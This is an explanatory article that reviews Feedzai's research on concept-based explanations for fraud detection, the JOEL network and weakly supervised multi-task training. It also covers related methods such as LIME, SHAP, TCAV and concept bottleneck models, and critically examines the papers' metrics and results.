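# Concept-Based Explanations for Fraud Detection: Catarina Belém's Work at Feedzai

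## Explaining fraud decisions to analysts before 2020

Merchants and payment companies detect fraudulent payments with a mix of hand-written rules, machine-learning models and human reviewers, called fraud analysts. The models return a risk score, which alone gives an analyst little idea of what to check. A concept-based explanation adds a short list of concepts, which are named patterns that an analyst would recognise, such as "Suspicious Email" or "All details match".

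Researchers at Feedzai, a company that uses machine learning to prevent financial crime, published two workshop papers on concept-based explanations. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) introduced JOEL, a neural network that predicts both whether a payment is fraudulent and which concepts apply to it. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of training such a network when experts have labelled only a few payments by hand.

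Vladimir Balayan led the work on JOEL and is the paper's first author. The workshop version lists Balayan's affiliations as Feedzai and Universidade NOVA. Balayan also wrote a master's thesis on the system, *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2020), and its record lists two of the paper's co-authors, Pedro Saleiro of Feedzai and Ludwig Krippahl of the university, as contributors. Catarina Belém, then a research data scientist at Feedzai, was third of five authors on the JOEL paper, presented at the HAMLETS workshop at NeurIPS 2020, and first of four on the follow-up, presented at an ICLR 2021 workshop on weakly supervised learning. Belém has since moved to a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, and to research on language models. *From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models generate made-up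 content when they summarise several documents.

### How a payment reaches an analyst

The 2020 experiments used an online retailer's data on about 9.3 million payments, roughly 2% of which were fraudulent. As Balayan and colleagues describe the process, a new payment first passes through expert-written rules. An anomalous amount or a blacklisted IP address, for instance, triggers a rule. A machine-learning model then gives the payment a risk score. The system automatically accepts the payments with the lowest scores and rejects those with the highest. Payments with scores in between fall into a review band, whose limits the business sets, and go to an analyst. The analyst inspects the transaction data, the score and any accompanying explanation, then accepts or rejects the payment.

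Analysts see only the payments that cannot be decided from the model's score alone. An explanation could help most with these payments, but they are also where the model is least reliable. The analysts know fraud well and are trained to spot suspicious evidence. They work in Feedzai's case management application but, as Balayan's thesis stresses, have no background in machine learning.

### LIME and SHAP

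The usual way to explain a single prediction was to score each of the model's input features. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) applied the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, to fraud models and noted that researchers had paid little attention to how long such explanations take to compute in a real-time system.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain any classifier's predictions without looking inside the classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of a case by switching parts of it off at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fit minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, π is the weighting, L measures how badly g imitates f near the case, and Ω measures how complicated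 g is. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If a model diagnosed a patient with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how far each moves the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all orders.

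In an invented example, a fraud model has two features and an average score of 2%. Learning that the card is new raises the score to 10%, and then learning that the delivery address is abroad raises it to 40%. In the reverse order, the foreign address raises the score to 6% and the new card raises it to 40%. The new card is credited with the average of its two increases, 8 and 34 percentage points, which is 21. The foreign address is credited with the average of 30 and 4, which is 17. Together they account for the full 38 points between the average and the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive method of scoring features has this property and two others they considered desirable. Computing these feature scores exactly is hard, so practical versions approximate them.

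Balayan and colleagues argued that lists of features and scores are too specific and too technical for domain experts, and that most explanation methods cater to data scientists. Belém and colleagues contrasted two labels, "MCC=7801" and "Suspicious payment". MCC stands for merchant category code, a number that card networks use for a seller's line of business, and 7801 is the code for licensed online casinos. An analyst who reads that "MCC=7801" raised the score has to know the code, work out why it points to fraud, and then decide what to look at. "Suspicious payment" uses language analysts already know, but it is vaguer because it does not identify which detail of the payment is wrong. In later slides, Feedzai (2024) added that feature scores are hardest to read when there are many features, and that this matters most when people must decide quickly.

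Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, would have agreed with much of this. They wrote that nobody can be expected to follow an explanation with hundreds of contributing features, that interpretability depends on the audience, and that an explanation may need different inputs from those of the model. LIME can therefore use terms that are easier to understand, provided that someone defines them and can translate them back into the model's inputs. The 2020 paper argues that LIME and SHAP fail fraud analysts but reports no experiment to show it. Feedzai researchers tested the methods with analysts only afterwards.

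### Earlier work on concepts

Much of the early research on concepts dealt with image models, whose raw features are pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to a class. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped". TCAV then computes the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Because any random set of pictures also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts with unstable results. They also applied TCAV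 to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV's results describe a whole class, so they don't give a fraud analyst the reason for a decision on a single payment.

TCAV depends on someone thinking of the right concept to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, addressed that with ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, groups similar segments into concepts and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. It picked out the tyres and the police logo for police vans, and ranked the players' jerseys above the ball for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust feature scores. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw identical feature-based explanations confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE only on images, and a payment record has no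 patches to cut out and show an analyst.

TCAV and ACE explain a model after it has been trained. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) makes the explanation part of the model. In its simplest form, the prediction is a sum, θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in case x and θᵢ(x) is that concept's relevance to the case. A penalty in training keeps the relevance scores similar for similar cases. The network can learn the concepts itself, and a person then works out what each one means by looking at typical examples. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes. The paper also tests the method on COMPAS, a set of reoffending risk scores that American courts use in bail decisions. The drawback for fraud analysts is that a concept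 the network learns itself may not match any term they use.

Concept bottleneck models use a set of concepts chosen before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and another, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). In the joint version, training minimises the error on the answer plus the error on the concepts multiplied by a weight, λ.

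The joint model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis on knee X-rays. Its error on the severity scale was 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. It did slightly worse on photographs of birds, misclassifying 19.9% compared with the ordinary network's 17.5%. A radiologist who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues presented the idea as a revival, tracing it to work on face and animal recognition in 2009 and to a 2018 system for diagnosing retinal disease.

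IBM researchers designed their method, TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), around the person who receives the explanation. It first appeared in a May 2018 preprint, *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, and Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) published it in the paper *TED*. They compare it to training a new loan officer. The supervisor shows the officer past applications, approves or rejects each one, and gives a reason such as "insufficient salary". A TED training example likewise contains the features, the decision and the explanation. The simplest version merges the decision and explanation into one label, trains any ordinary classifier on the merged labels, and splits each prediction back into its two parts.

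The preprint version, *TED* (2018), tests the method on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications. The data came without explanations, so the researchers generated them from two rules, which gave eight possible explanations. The classifier chose the right explanation 99.4% of the time, and its accuracy on the decision rose from 99.2% to 99.6%. However, the researchers had changed the repayment labels wherever they conflicted with the rules, and they acknowledged that this might have made the accuracies artificially high. A classifier can evidently learn simple rules like these, but real loan officers' reasons may be much messier.

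A few months later, the same group published an approach closer to JOEL's. In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Codella, Hind and colleagues trained a single network with shared layers and separate outputs for the decision and the explanation, using images of skin lesions and data about smells. JOEL computes its decision from its concept scores, whereas this network's decision does not depend on the predicted explanation.

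### Was JOEL the first?

Balayan and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no research work" on high-level concept-based explanations for decision-making tasks. They regarded most existing concept methods as specific to computer vision. They discussed one medical method, Doctor XAI, but set it aside because they thought its explanations describe the input features and convey no domain knowledge about the decision.

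Taken literally, the claim is wrong. TED had paired loan decisions with reasons in a loan officer's terms two years earlier. Concept bottleneck models had appeared in July 2020 with an application to grading arthritis, and Belém and colleagues list medical diagnosis as an example of a decision-making task. The JOEL paper cites neither work. The 2021 paper cites concept bottleneck models but not TED.

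IBM's loan explanations were synthetic, with one reason per decision, and Koh and colleagues used X-rays for which radiologists had already assessed the concepts. Feedzai had millions of real payments but almost no concept labels, and each payment might call for several concepts at once. JOEL therefore took labels from existing fraud rules and then learned from analysts' feedback. The IBM researchers had already suggested something similar for datasets that lack explanations, which was to generate them from an outside source of knowledge, such as the medical website WebMD.

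### How the papers measure performance

For the decision task, both papers use recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of frauds caught when a set share of legitimate payments is wrongly flagged. Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. At a false positive rate of 3%, the threshold is set so that 294 of the 9,800 legitimate payments are flagged. If 50 frauds also score above that threshold, recall is 25%, and only about one in seven flagged payments is a fraud. The rate is fixed because the retailer wants to avoid bothering honest customers. It is 3% in the 2020 paper and 5% in the 2021 paper. The looser limit makes a higher recall easier to reach, so the two papers' recall figures are not directly comparable.

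The 2020 paper evaluates concept predictions with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, suppose "Suspicious Email" applies to two of five payments. The model scores those two at 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six pairs of one positive and one negative payment correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones. Balayan and colleagues average the AUC over all concepts, so rare and common concepts count equally.

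The 2021 paper switches to mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model puts the right concepts near the top of its list. If "Suspicious Email" and "Suspicious Payment" apply to a payment and a model ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at rank one, where the only concept listed is correct, and 0.5 at rank four, where two of four are correct. The average precision for this payment is therefore 0.75. The mAP is the mean over many payments, and it can also be computed separately for each concept. Belém and colleagues preferred it because it does not require every explanation to have the same length. Unlike AUC, mAP has no fixed value for guessing, because a random ranking scores higher when more of the concepts apply.

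## 2020: JOEL learns from fraud rules and analysts' feedback

JOEL, short for "Jointly learned cOncept-based ExpLanations", is a neural network with three parts. Several hidden layers process the details of a payment, a concept layer turns their output into concept scores, and a decision layer computes the fraud score from those scores. The analyst receives the fraud score and the concepts.

### One payment through the network

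The network's input is a list of numbers describing the payment. In a later patent filing, Belém and colleagues give as examples the purchase amount, the time between the customer's recent purchases, and whether the billing address matches the one on file, coded as 1 or 0.

Suppose a customer who has tried several cards this week places an order. This example uses a network with only four concepts, and the scores and weights below are invented. The hidden layers combine the input numbers step by step, and the concept layer produces one raw number for each concept. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts each raw number z into a score between 0 and 1. It scores each concept separately, so several can have high scores at once. The decision layer then multiplies each score by a weight learned in training.

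| Concept | Score (invented) | Weight (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Payment | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Suspicious Customer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Suspicious Email | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All details match | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.2. The decision layer subtracts a constant of 1, which leaves 1.2 for "fraud", against 0 for "legitimate". A second function, the softmax, turns these two numbers into scores that sum to one. The fraud score is e^1.2/(e^1.2 + e^0), or about 0.77. If the threshold for showing a concept is 0.5, the analyst sees a fraud score of 0.77 with the concepts "Suspicious Payment" and "Suspicious Customer".

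The decision layer receives no information about the payment except the concept scores. If the score for "Suspicious Payment" were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the fraud score would fall to 0.40. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, JOEL's explanation consists of the numbers it uses to compute the decision. But Balayan and colleagues cautioned that the network may not use the concepts' meaning in its decision.

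The JOEL model they selected had five hidden layers, with 128, 128, 64, 64 and 32 neurons. They describe the concept layer as having 32 neurons and the decision layer as having 14. Both numbers are puzzling, because the results cover 12 concepts and a fraud decision has only two outcomes. Belém and colleagues used 14 concepts the following year, so the 14 neurons may belong to the concept layer, but this isn't confirmed in either paper.

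### The two losses

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. JOEL has one loss for each task. The decision loss is

L_D = −Σ yᵢ log qᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for the other, and qᵢ is the softmax score for that outcome. If the payment in the example was fraudulent, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. A fraud score of 0.10 would have given a loss of 2.3.

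For the concept task, the paper prints a similar formula:

L_S = −Σ sᵢ log pᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if concept i applies to the payment and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the concept's sigmoid score. The formula works for the decision because the two softmax scores must sum to one, so raising the wrong one lowers the right one. Concept scores don't have to sum to one, and when a concept is absent its term is zero, so the formula does not penalize a high score for it.

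The usual loss for this kind of task, binary cross-entropy, has a second term for the absent concepts:

L = −Σ [sᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

If only "Suspicious Payment" and "Suspicious Customer" apply to the example payment, the printed loss is 0.46 and the full loss is 0.79. If the network instead scored all four concepts 0.99, the printed loss would fall to 0.02, while the full loss would rise to 9.23. The printed formula therefore rewards a network for predicting that every concept applies to every payment. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in image classification, where training without a penalty for false positives collapses to a model that always predicts "present".

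In JOEL's later results, the model separates present from absent concepts well on rule-derived labels, which suggests that the shorter formula is a misprint and that the researchers trained with the full version. However, Belém and colleagues repeated the shorter formula in the patent filing.

JOEL minimises the two losses together. The 2020 version gives them equal weight, and the 2021 paper made the weighting adjustable. During training, backpropagation works out how each weight in the network contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. The adjustment at the concept layer combines one part that moves the scores towards the concept labels with another that moves them towards values that would improve the fraud decision. A concept score can therefore pick up information that helps to detect fraud but has little to do with the concept's name, a problem known as concept leakage.

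### Turning fraud rules into concept labels

To train the concept layer, the researchers needed payments labelled with concepts. They first drew up a taxonomy, or structured list, of concepts with the help of fraud analysts. It uses short keywords and groups narrow patterns under broader ones. For example, "Malformed address" and "malformed name" both belong to "Suspicious billing shipping", which directs the analyst to the billing and delivery details. Nine of the 12 concepts in the results describe something suspicious. The other three, "All details match", "Nothing suspicious" and "Good customer history", describe signs of a legitimate payment.

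The retailer's data had a fraud label for every payment but no concept labels. To supply them, Balayan and colleagues turned to distant supervision, a technique that natural language researchers had used to label text automatically from databases and dictionaries. The existing source in this case was the set of expert-written rules that already screened payments. Each rule has a description, from which a person can tell which concepts it relates to. The paper gives two examples:

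| Rule | Concepts |
|---|---|
| The order includes types of product with a high fraud risk | Suspicious Items |
| Within seven days, the customer has tried to pay with a set number of cards | Suspicious Customer, Suspicious Payment |

A payment that triggers both rules receives all three concepts as labels. Fraud specialists supervised the full mapping, which contains 300 associations between rules and concepts. With this mapping, the researchers could label all 9.3 million payments without anyone reviewing them individually.

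The quality of the labels depends on the rules. Fraud teams write rules to catch anomalies, so only a small fraction of them correspond to signs of a legitimate payment. Coverage is also uneven among the suspicious concepts. Only five rules map to "Suspicious Delivery", and payments rarely trigger any of them.

These gaps create wrong labels as well as missing ones. If no relevant rule fires, the payment is labeled as lacking the concept, even if an analyst would have seen it at once. Cole and colleagues studied the same shortcut with images, where they treated every unrecorded label as absent. Most of those assumptions were correct, but the few wrong ones could still reduce performance significantly. In Feedzai's data, the problem is probably worst for the three legitimate concepts, because a genuine customer with a long, clean history may trigger no rule.

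### Labels from three analysts

The researchers could not tell from rule-derived labels whether JOEL's explanations matched an analyst's judgement, so they also ran a labelling campaign with three of Feedzai's fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed each payment much as they normally would, then selected the concepts they had noticed and gave their fraud decision. They labelled 1,561 payments.

The researchers set a minimum accuracy for the analysts who would teach the model, so that poor feedback would not damage it. In a small preliminary test, the three analysts scored 0.636, 0.612 and 0.597, against a minimum of 0.5. That minimum is low; if half the test payments were fraudulent, random guessing would reach it about half the time. The paper calls the scores "proxy measures" and gives no details of the test, so they do not show how well the analysts perform in their normal work. The researchers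 also do not report how often two analysts chose the same concepts for the same payment.

The researchers trained models on the first 800 labelled payments and used the next 200 to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They then retrained the chosen model on all 1,000 and tested it on the last 561.

### Does the design help to catch fraud?

The first experiment used only rule-derived concept labels. The researchers split the 9.3 million payments by date, with 47% for training, 16% for validation, 9% for testing and 28% for a final "production" set. The production set came two months after the test set, to imitate the delay between choosing a model and deploying it.

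The researchers compared JOEL with a baseline network that predicts the fraud decision and the concepts side by side from the same hidden layers, so its fraud score does not depend on the concept scores. Belém and colleagues later warned that such a network may learn decisions that are disconnected from its explanations. The researchers trained 71 models of each type, varying settings such as the number and size of the layers, and selected the one with the highest fraud recall, using concept quality only to break ties.

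The best JOEL model had a recall of 22.81% at a 3% false positive rate, compared with 19.95% for the best baseline. JOEL models took 14 of the top 15 places on this measure, and the best baseline came twelfth. But some baseline models predicted the concepts better than JOEL did.

About 1.5% of the payments in the test set were fraudulent. In 10,000 such payments, JOEL would catch about 34 of 150 frauds and wrongly flag about 296 legitimate payments. At this threshold, it misses more than three-quarters of the frauds, and about nine in ten of its alerts are false. The best baseline would catch about 30 frauds with the same number of false alarms, while flagging 3% of payments at random would catch only four or five.

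The test set contained about 840,000 payments, so a gap of nearly three percentage points is unlikely to be due to which payments happened to be in it. The recall of 22.81% is probably somewhat too high, though, because the researchers used the same test set to pick their best model. The production set could have provided a less biased figure, but the paper reports only concept results for it. The experiment also includes no comparison with a network trained only to detect fraud, or with the retailer's existing model. It therefore supports placing the concepts before the decision instead of beside it, but does not show whether adding concepts makes fraud detection better or worse.

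### Do the concepts match the analysts' judgement?

On the production set, the selected model had a mean concept AUC of 0.8446 against rule-derived labels. Five concepts scored above 0.9, and only "Suspicious Delivery" and "All details match" fell below 0.65. Balayan and colleagues attributed the weak results to poor rule coverage. A high score here means that JOEL can reproduce the rules' labels, including on payments from several months after its training data, but not necessarily that an analyst would choose the same concepts.

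The researchers then tested the same model on the 561 payments with expert labels, and its mean AUC was 0.5393, barely better than guessing. In the next stage, human teaching, they continued training the model on the analysts' labels. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, from 0.0001 to 0.05 so that the small set of expert labels could change the model substantially. The mean AUC rose to 0.6125. The paper's abstract reports this increase of 0.0732 as a 13.57% improvement, relative to the starting value.

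| Concept | AUC, rule-derived labels | AUC, expert labels, before teaching | AUC, expert labels, after teaching | Change from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Items | 0.850 | 0.291 | 0.712 | +0.421 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.919 | 0.476 | 0.722 | +0.246 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.892 | 0.594 | 0.753 | +0.159 |
| Suspicious Email | 0.938 | 0.623 | 0.722 | +0.099 |
| All details match | 0.647 | 0.350 | 0.398 | +0.048 |
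| Suspicious Device | 0.886 | 0.735 | 0.780 | +0.045 |
| Suspicious Delivery | 0.647 | 0.596 | 0.637 | +0.041 |
| Suspicious Payment | 0.916 | 0.697 | 0.717 | +0.020 |
| High speed ordering | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.687 | −0.049 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.717 | 0.415 | 0.343 | −0.073 |
| Suspicious Customer | 0.940 | 0.462 | 0.364 | −0.098 |
| Good customer history | 0.837 | 0.425 | 0.327 | −0.098 |

The drop before teaching is largest for "Suspicious Items". JOEL had learned the rules' version of this concept well, but when it compared a payment that analysts had given the label with one they had not, it ranked the wrong one higher about 71% of the time. The analysts evidently used different criteria for the label than the rules did. Belém and colleagues later found little overlap between rule-derived and expert labels. Part of the drop may also be because the production set and the 561 hand-labelled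 payments were different samples.

Teaching improved JOEL's detection of eight concepts and worsened it for four. "Suspicious Items" accounts for 55% of the net gain in the table, and the average for the other 11 concepts rose only from about 0.555 to 0.586. Four concepts ended below chance, including all three signs of a legitimate payment, which would falsely reassure an analyst deciding whether to approve an order. For example, JOEL tended to score "Good customer history" higher when analysts had not seen a good history than when they had.

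The 12 expert-label AUCs listed in the paper also do not match its printed means. They average 0.533 before teaching and 0.597 after it, a rise of 11.9%, but the paper gives means of 0.5393 and 0.6125 without explaining the difference. The 12 AUCs against rule-derived labels do average 0.8446, as printed, so the paper's arithmetic is not generally wrong. The printed expert-label means may include two concepts that the table omits, which would fit the 14 concepts of the 2021 paper. The difference is small and does not change the overall result.

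### Why teaching made some concepts worse

Balayan and colleagues suggested that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently. One analyst might call a customer suspicious after a single odd detail, and another only after a history of disputed payments, which would give the network contradictory feedback. They proposed a filter that keeps feedback only when several analysts agree. More than one analyst would have to label each payment, so the same amount of work would yield fewer labelled payments.

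The explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't fully account for the results. Random disagreement would push a concept's AUC towards 0.5, so scores between 0.33 and 0.40 suggest a systematic problem. The network may have learned a misleading version of the legitimate concepts from the rules, and 1,000 expert-labelled payments may not have been enough to correct it. Some concepts may also have applied to very few of the 561 test payments, in which case their AUCs could vary widely by chance. The paper gives neither the number of examples for each concept nor any margin of error.

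The paper also doesn't report fraud recall after teaching, although its conclusion mentions gains in "predictive accuracy and explainability". This matters because teaching changes the concept scores that the fraud decision depends on, and the new learning rate was 500 times the old one. Belém and colleagues warned in the follow-up that updates that are too large at this stage can make a network unlearn the decision task.

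JOEL is designed to run in a continuous loop. It shows an analyst its fraud score and concepts, the analyst makes a decision and marks the concepts that justified it, and the network updates after every preset number of reviews. The experiment instead used one fixed set of labels, split once into training and test data. It could not show whether repeated updates would keep improving the explanations, or whether analysts would start to agree with whatever concepts JOEL displayed and so reinforce its mistakes. The researchers also did not measure whether the explanations helped analysts make faster or more accurate decisions, and left the system's usefulness to analysts for future work.

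## 2021: combining many rule-derived labels with few expert labels

Fraud-prevention systems routinely store the outcome of every payment, but few companies have a system for recording which patterns an analyst noticed, and any notes tend to be too unstructured for a program to process. Fraud labels are therefore much more plentiful than concept labels. For their follow-up to JOEL, Belém and colleagues had about six million online payments with known fraud outcomes, but analysts had assigned concepts to only about 1,300 of them. The researchers wanted to know how best to train one network to predict both fraud and concepts with so few concept labels.

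The network has the same design as JOEL but covers 14 concepts. The researchers again used fraud rules to derive concept labels for the remaining payments.

### Weighting the two tasks

Instead of giving the two losses equal weight, as in 2020, the new version combines them as

L = αL_D + (1 − α)L_E

where L_D is the decision loss, L_E is the concept loss, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose before training. Suppose that training could produce either of two networks, with these invented losses:

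| | Decision loss | Concept loss | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

At α = 0.5, network B has the lower total, so training favours the network with the better explanations. The two totals are equal at α = 2/3. At α = 0.9, training favours network A, which is better at detecting fraud. At α = 1, the concept labels have no effect, and the concept layer becomes an ordinary hidden layer with concept names attached to its outputs.

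In the patent filing, Belém and colleagues describe α = 0.5 as equal weighting. However, their concept loss is a sum over all the concepts, so even at that setting it can be much larger than the decision loss and influence training more. They tried several values of α, along with different learning rates and numbers and sizes of layers, but did not report which α their best models used.

### Three training strategies

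The simplest strategy, which served as the baseline, used only expert labels. The researchers trained networks on 842 payments that had both a fraud label and concept labels from an analyst.

Two-stage learning starts with pre-training on about 4.8 million payments with true fraud labels and rule-derived concept labels. The researchers trained 27 models for each of two random seeds, which set the random parts of training, such as a network's starting weights. They kept the models that no other model beat on both tasks. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they continued training these models on either expert-labelled payments alone or a mix of expert-labelled and rule-labelled payments.

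JOEL's human teaching in 2020 was already a form of two-stage learning. Belém and colleagues noted that overly large updates or too many passes through the small dataset can make a network unlearn the decision task. The risk is greater when the two datasets differ, and here 37% of the hand-labelled payments were fraudulent, compared with 2% of the large training set. They therefore proposed freezing the hidden layers during fine-tuning, so that only the concept and decision layers could change.

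Freezing the hidden layers leaves few parameters to adjust. If the network had the same hidden layers as the 2020 model, the last of which has 32 neurons, fine-tuning would change fewer than 500 parameters and leave more than 30,000 fixed. This preserves what the network has learned about fraud and reduces how much it must learn from only 842 examples. The drawback is that the concept layer can use only what the hidden layers already extract from a payment. If pre-training on the rules led them to discard a detail that analysts rely on, fine-tuning cannot recover it.

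The third strategy, hybrid learning, has only one stage. The network learns from small batches of payments and updates its weights after each one. In every batch, 10% of the payments have expert labels and the rest have rule-derived labels. The researchers worried that a network trained first on rule-derived labels alone might pick up a bias that fine-tuning could not fully remove. They also expected mixed batches to make each update more informative.

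If the two datasets were pooled, only about one payment in 5,700 would have expert labels. Raising the share to 10% means repeating the expert-labelled payments. If the hybrid models used the same 842 payments, the network would train on each one more than 600 times during a single pass through the 4.8 million others. It could start to memorise the expert-labelled payments instead of learning what the analysts saw in them.

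### Results

The researchers compared the strategies on hand-labelled test payments, using recall at a 5% false positive rate and mAP.

| Training | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | About 15% for the best model | Above 50% for only six models |
| Pre-training on rule-derived labels | Above 50%, with some exceptions | Mostly 20–30% |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning on mixed batches | 45–80% | 28–40% or 45–60%, depending on the share of expert labels |
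| Pre-training, then fine-tuning on expert labels | Similar to before fine-tuning | Higher than before fine-tuning; includes the best overall trade-off |
| Hybrid learning from scratch | Above 54% for most models | Higher than after pre-training, lower than after fine-tuning |

The models trained only on expert labels detected fraud poorly. The best caught about 15% of frauds, while flagging payments at random would catch 5% at the same false positive rate. Longer training tended to make the models overfit, or learn peculiarities of the 842 payments that did not hold for others. Networks with fewer layers and lower learning rates did best.

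Pre-training on payments with 4.8 million rule-derived labels improved fraud detection but worsened concept prediction. Fraud recall rose above 50% for most models. The exceptions had small learning rates and gave more weight to the concept task. On that task, mAP fell well below that of the best models trained only on a few hundred expert labels.

Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost concept performance while leaving recall about the same, and very few models detected more fraud afterward. Models trained on mixed batches formed two clusters, with mAPs of 28–40% and 45–60%. Belém and colleagues attributed the difference to the share of expert labels in the batches, with larger shares leading to higher mAP. They judged that a model fine-tuned on expert labels alone had the best trade-off, which they defined loosely as reasonably good explanations without too much harm to fraud detection.

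Hybrid learning gave consistently decent results on both tasks, but its models generally did worse than the fine-tuned ones. The researchers tried it only with 10% expert labels. A larger share helped in fine-tuning and might have helped here too, so the experiment does not show that training in two stages is inherently better than training in one.

### Rules and analysts rarely chose the same concepts

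Belém and colleagues suggested that pre-training hurt the concept task because the two kinds of label had a low Jaccard index. This index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical sets score 1. Suppose the rules label a payment "Suspicious Items", "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment", while an analyst chooses "Suspicious Payment" and "Suspicious Email". The sets share one concept out of four, so the index is 0.25. The researchers did not publish the value they found or break it down by concept.

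The finding helps explain why JOEL's concept scores in 2020 agreed with the rules far better than with the analysts. It also limits how much additional rule-derived labels could help. A network can often average out random labelling errors with enough examples, but if rules and analysts consistently apply a concept to different payments, the network will only learn the rules' version more thoroughly.

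The pre-trained models may have performed close to chance. If two of the 14 concepts apply to a payment, a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.29, and if only one applies, about 0.23. An mAP of 20–30% would therefore be roughly chance level if the researchers averaged over payments. If they averaged over concepts, the chance level would depend on how common each concept is and could be much lower. The paper doesn't specify which average they used.

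One remedy, which Belém and colleagues mention in the patent filing, is to discard some rule-derived labels according to how well they match human ones. Feedzai researchers later replaced the rules with "Concept Teachers", models trained on expert labels to label the remaining payments.

### The gains of 417.8% and 9.26%

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 417.8% in the decision task and 9.26% in the concept task, both relative to the baseline trained on 842 payments. It does not give the absolute values or identify the models compared. If the baseline's recall was 15%, the decision-task improvement would bring it to about 78%, near the top of the range for fine-tuned models. The concept-task improvement would raise an mAP of 50% to about 55%.

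At the test period's fraud rate of 4%, 10,000 payments would include 400 frauds. A model with 15% recall would catch 60 of them, and one with 78% recall would catch about 312, each with 480 false alarms. These figures probably would not hold for all the retailer's payments, because the hand-labelled payments contained far more fraud and were evidently not a random sample.

Belém and colleagues wrote that the gain in fraud detection was "of no surprise", because the baseline had so little data. It learned from 842 fraud labels, while the other models learned from millions. Even with few concept labels, the researchers could have trained a stronger baseline by using all 4.8 million fraud labels for the decision task. They could have applied the concept loss only to the payments that analysts had labelled, by setting α to 1 in the formula for all other payments. Comparing this network with the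 two-stage models would show what the rule-derived labels add. Without that comparison, the gain in recall could be due entirely to the extra fraud labels.

The small gain in concept performance is more interesting because the baseline used the same kind of expert labels. It suggests that pre-training on millions of payments helped the network recognise concepts, even though the pre-trained models ranked concepts badly at first. The benefit could have come from the rule-derived labels or, again, from the fraud labels.

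### The cost of adding explanations

Belém and colleagues wrote that concept-based methods must not compromise the quality of the main task, which here is fraud detection. To test this, they would have needed an ordinary fraud classifier trained on the same 4.8 million payments without the concept task. They did not report one, so it is unknown how much detection performance a company would lose by adopting this design. The 2020 experiment also lacks this comparison.

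Basing decisions on concepts could substantially reduce fraud-detection accuracy, because the decision layer receives only 14 concept scores and loses any evidence of fraud they don't capture. Accuracy could also stay the same or improve, as it did in Koh and colleagues' work on knee X-rays, since learning related tasks together sometimes improves performance on both.

Feedzai's own researchers, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), later wrote in *ConceptDistil* that methods of this type, including JOEL, have "sub-par performance" on the main task. Three of the 2021 paper's four authors also co-wrote *ConceptDistil*. *ConceptDistil* supports the claim by citing general research on trade-offs in multi-task learning, not a measurement of how much performance JOEL loses.

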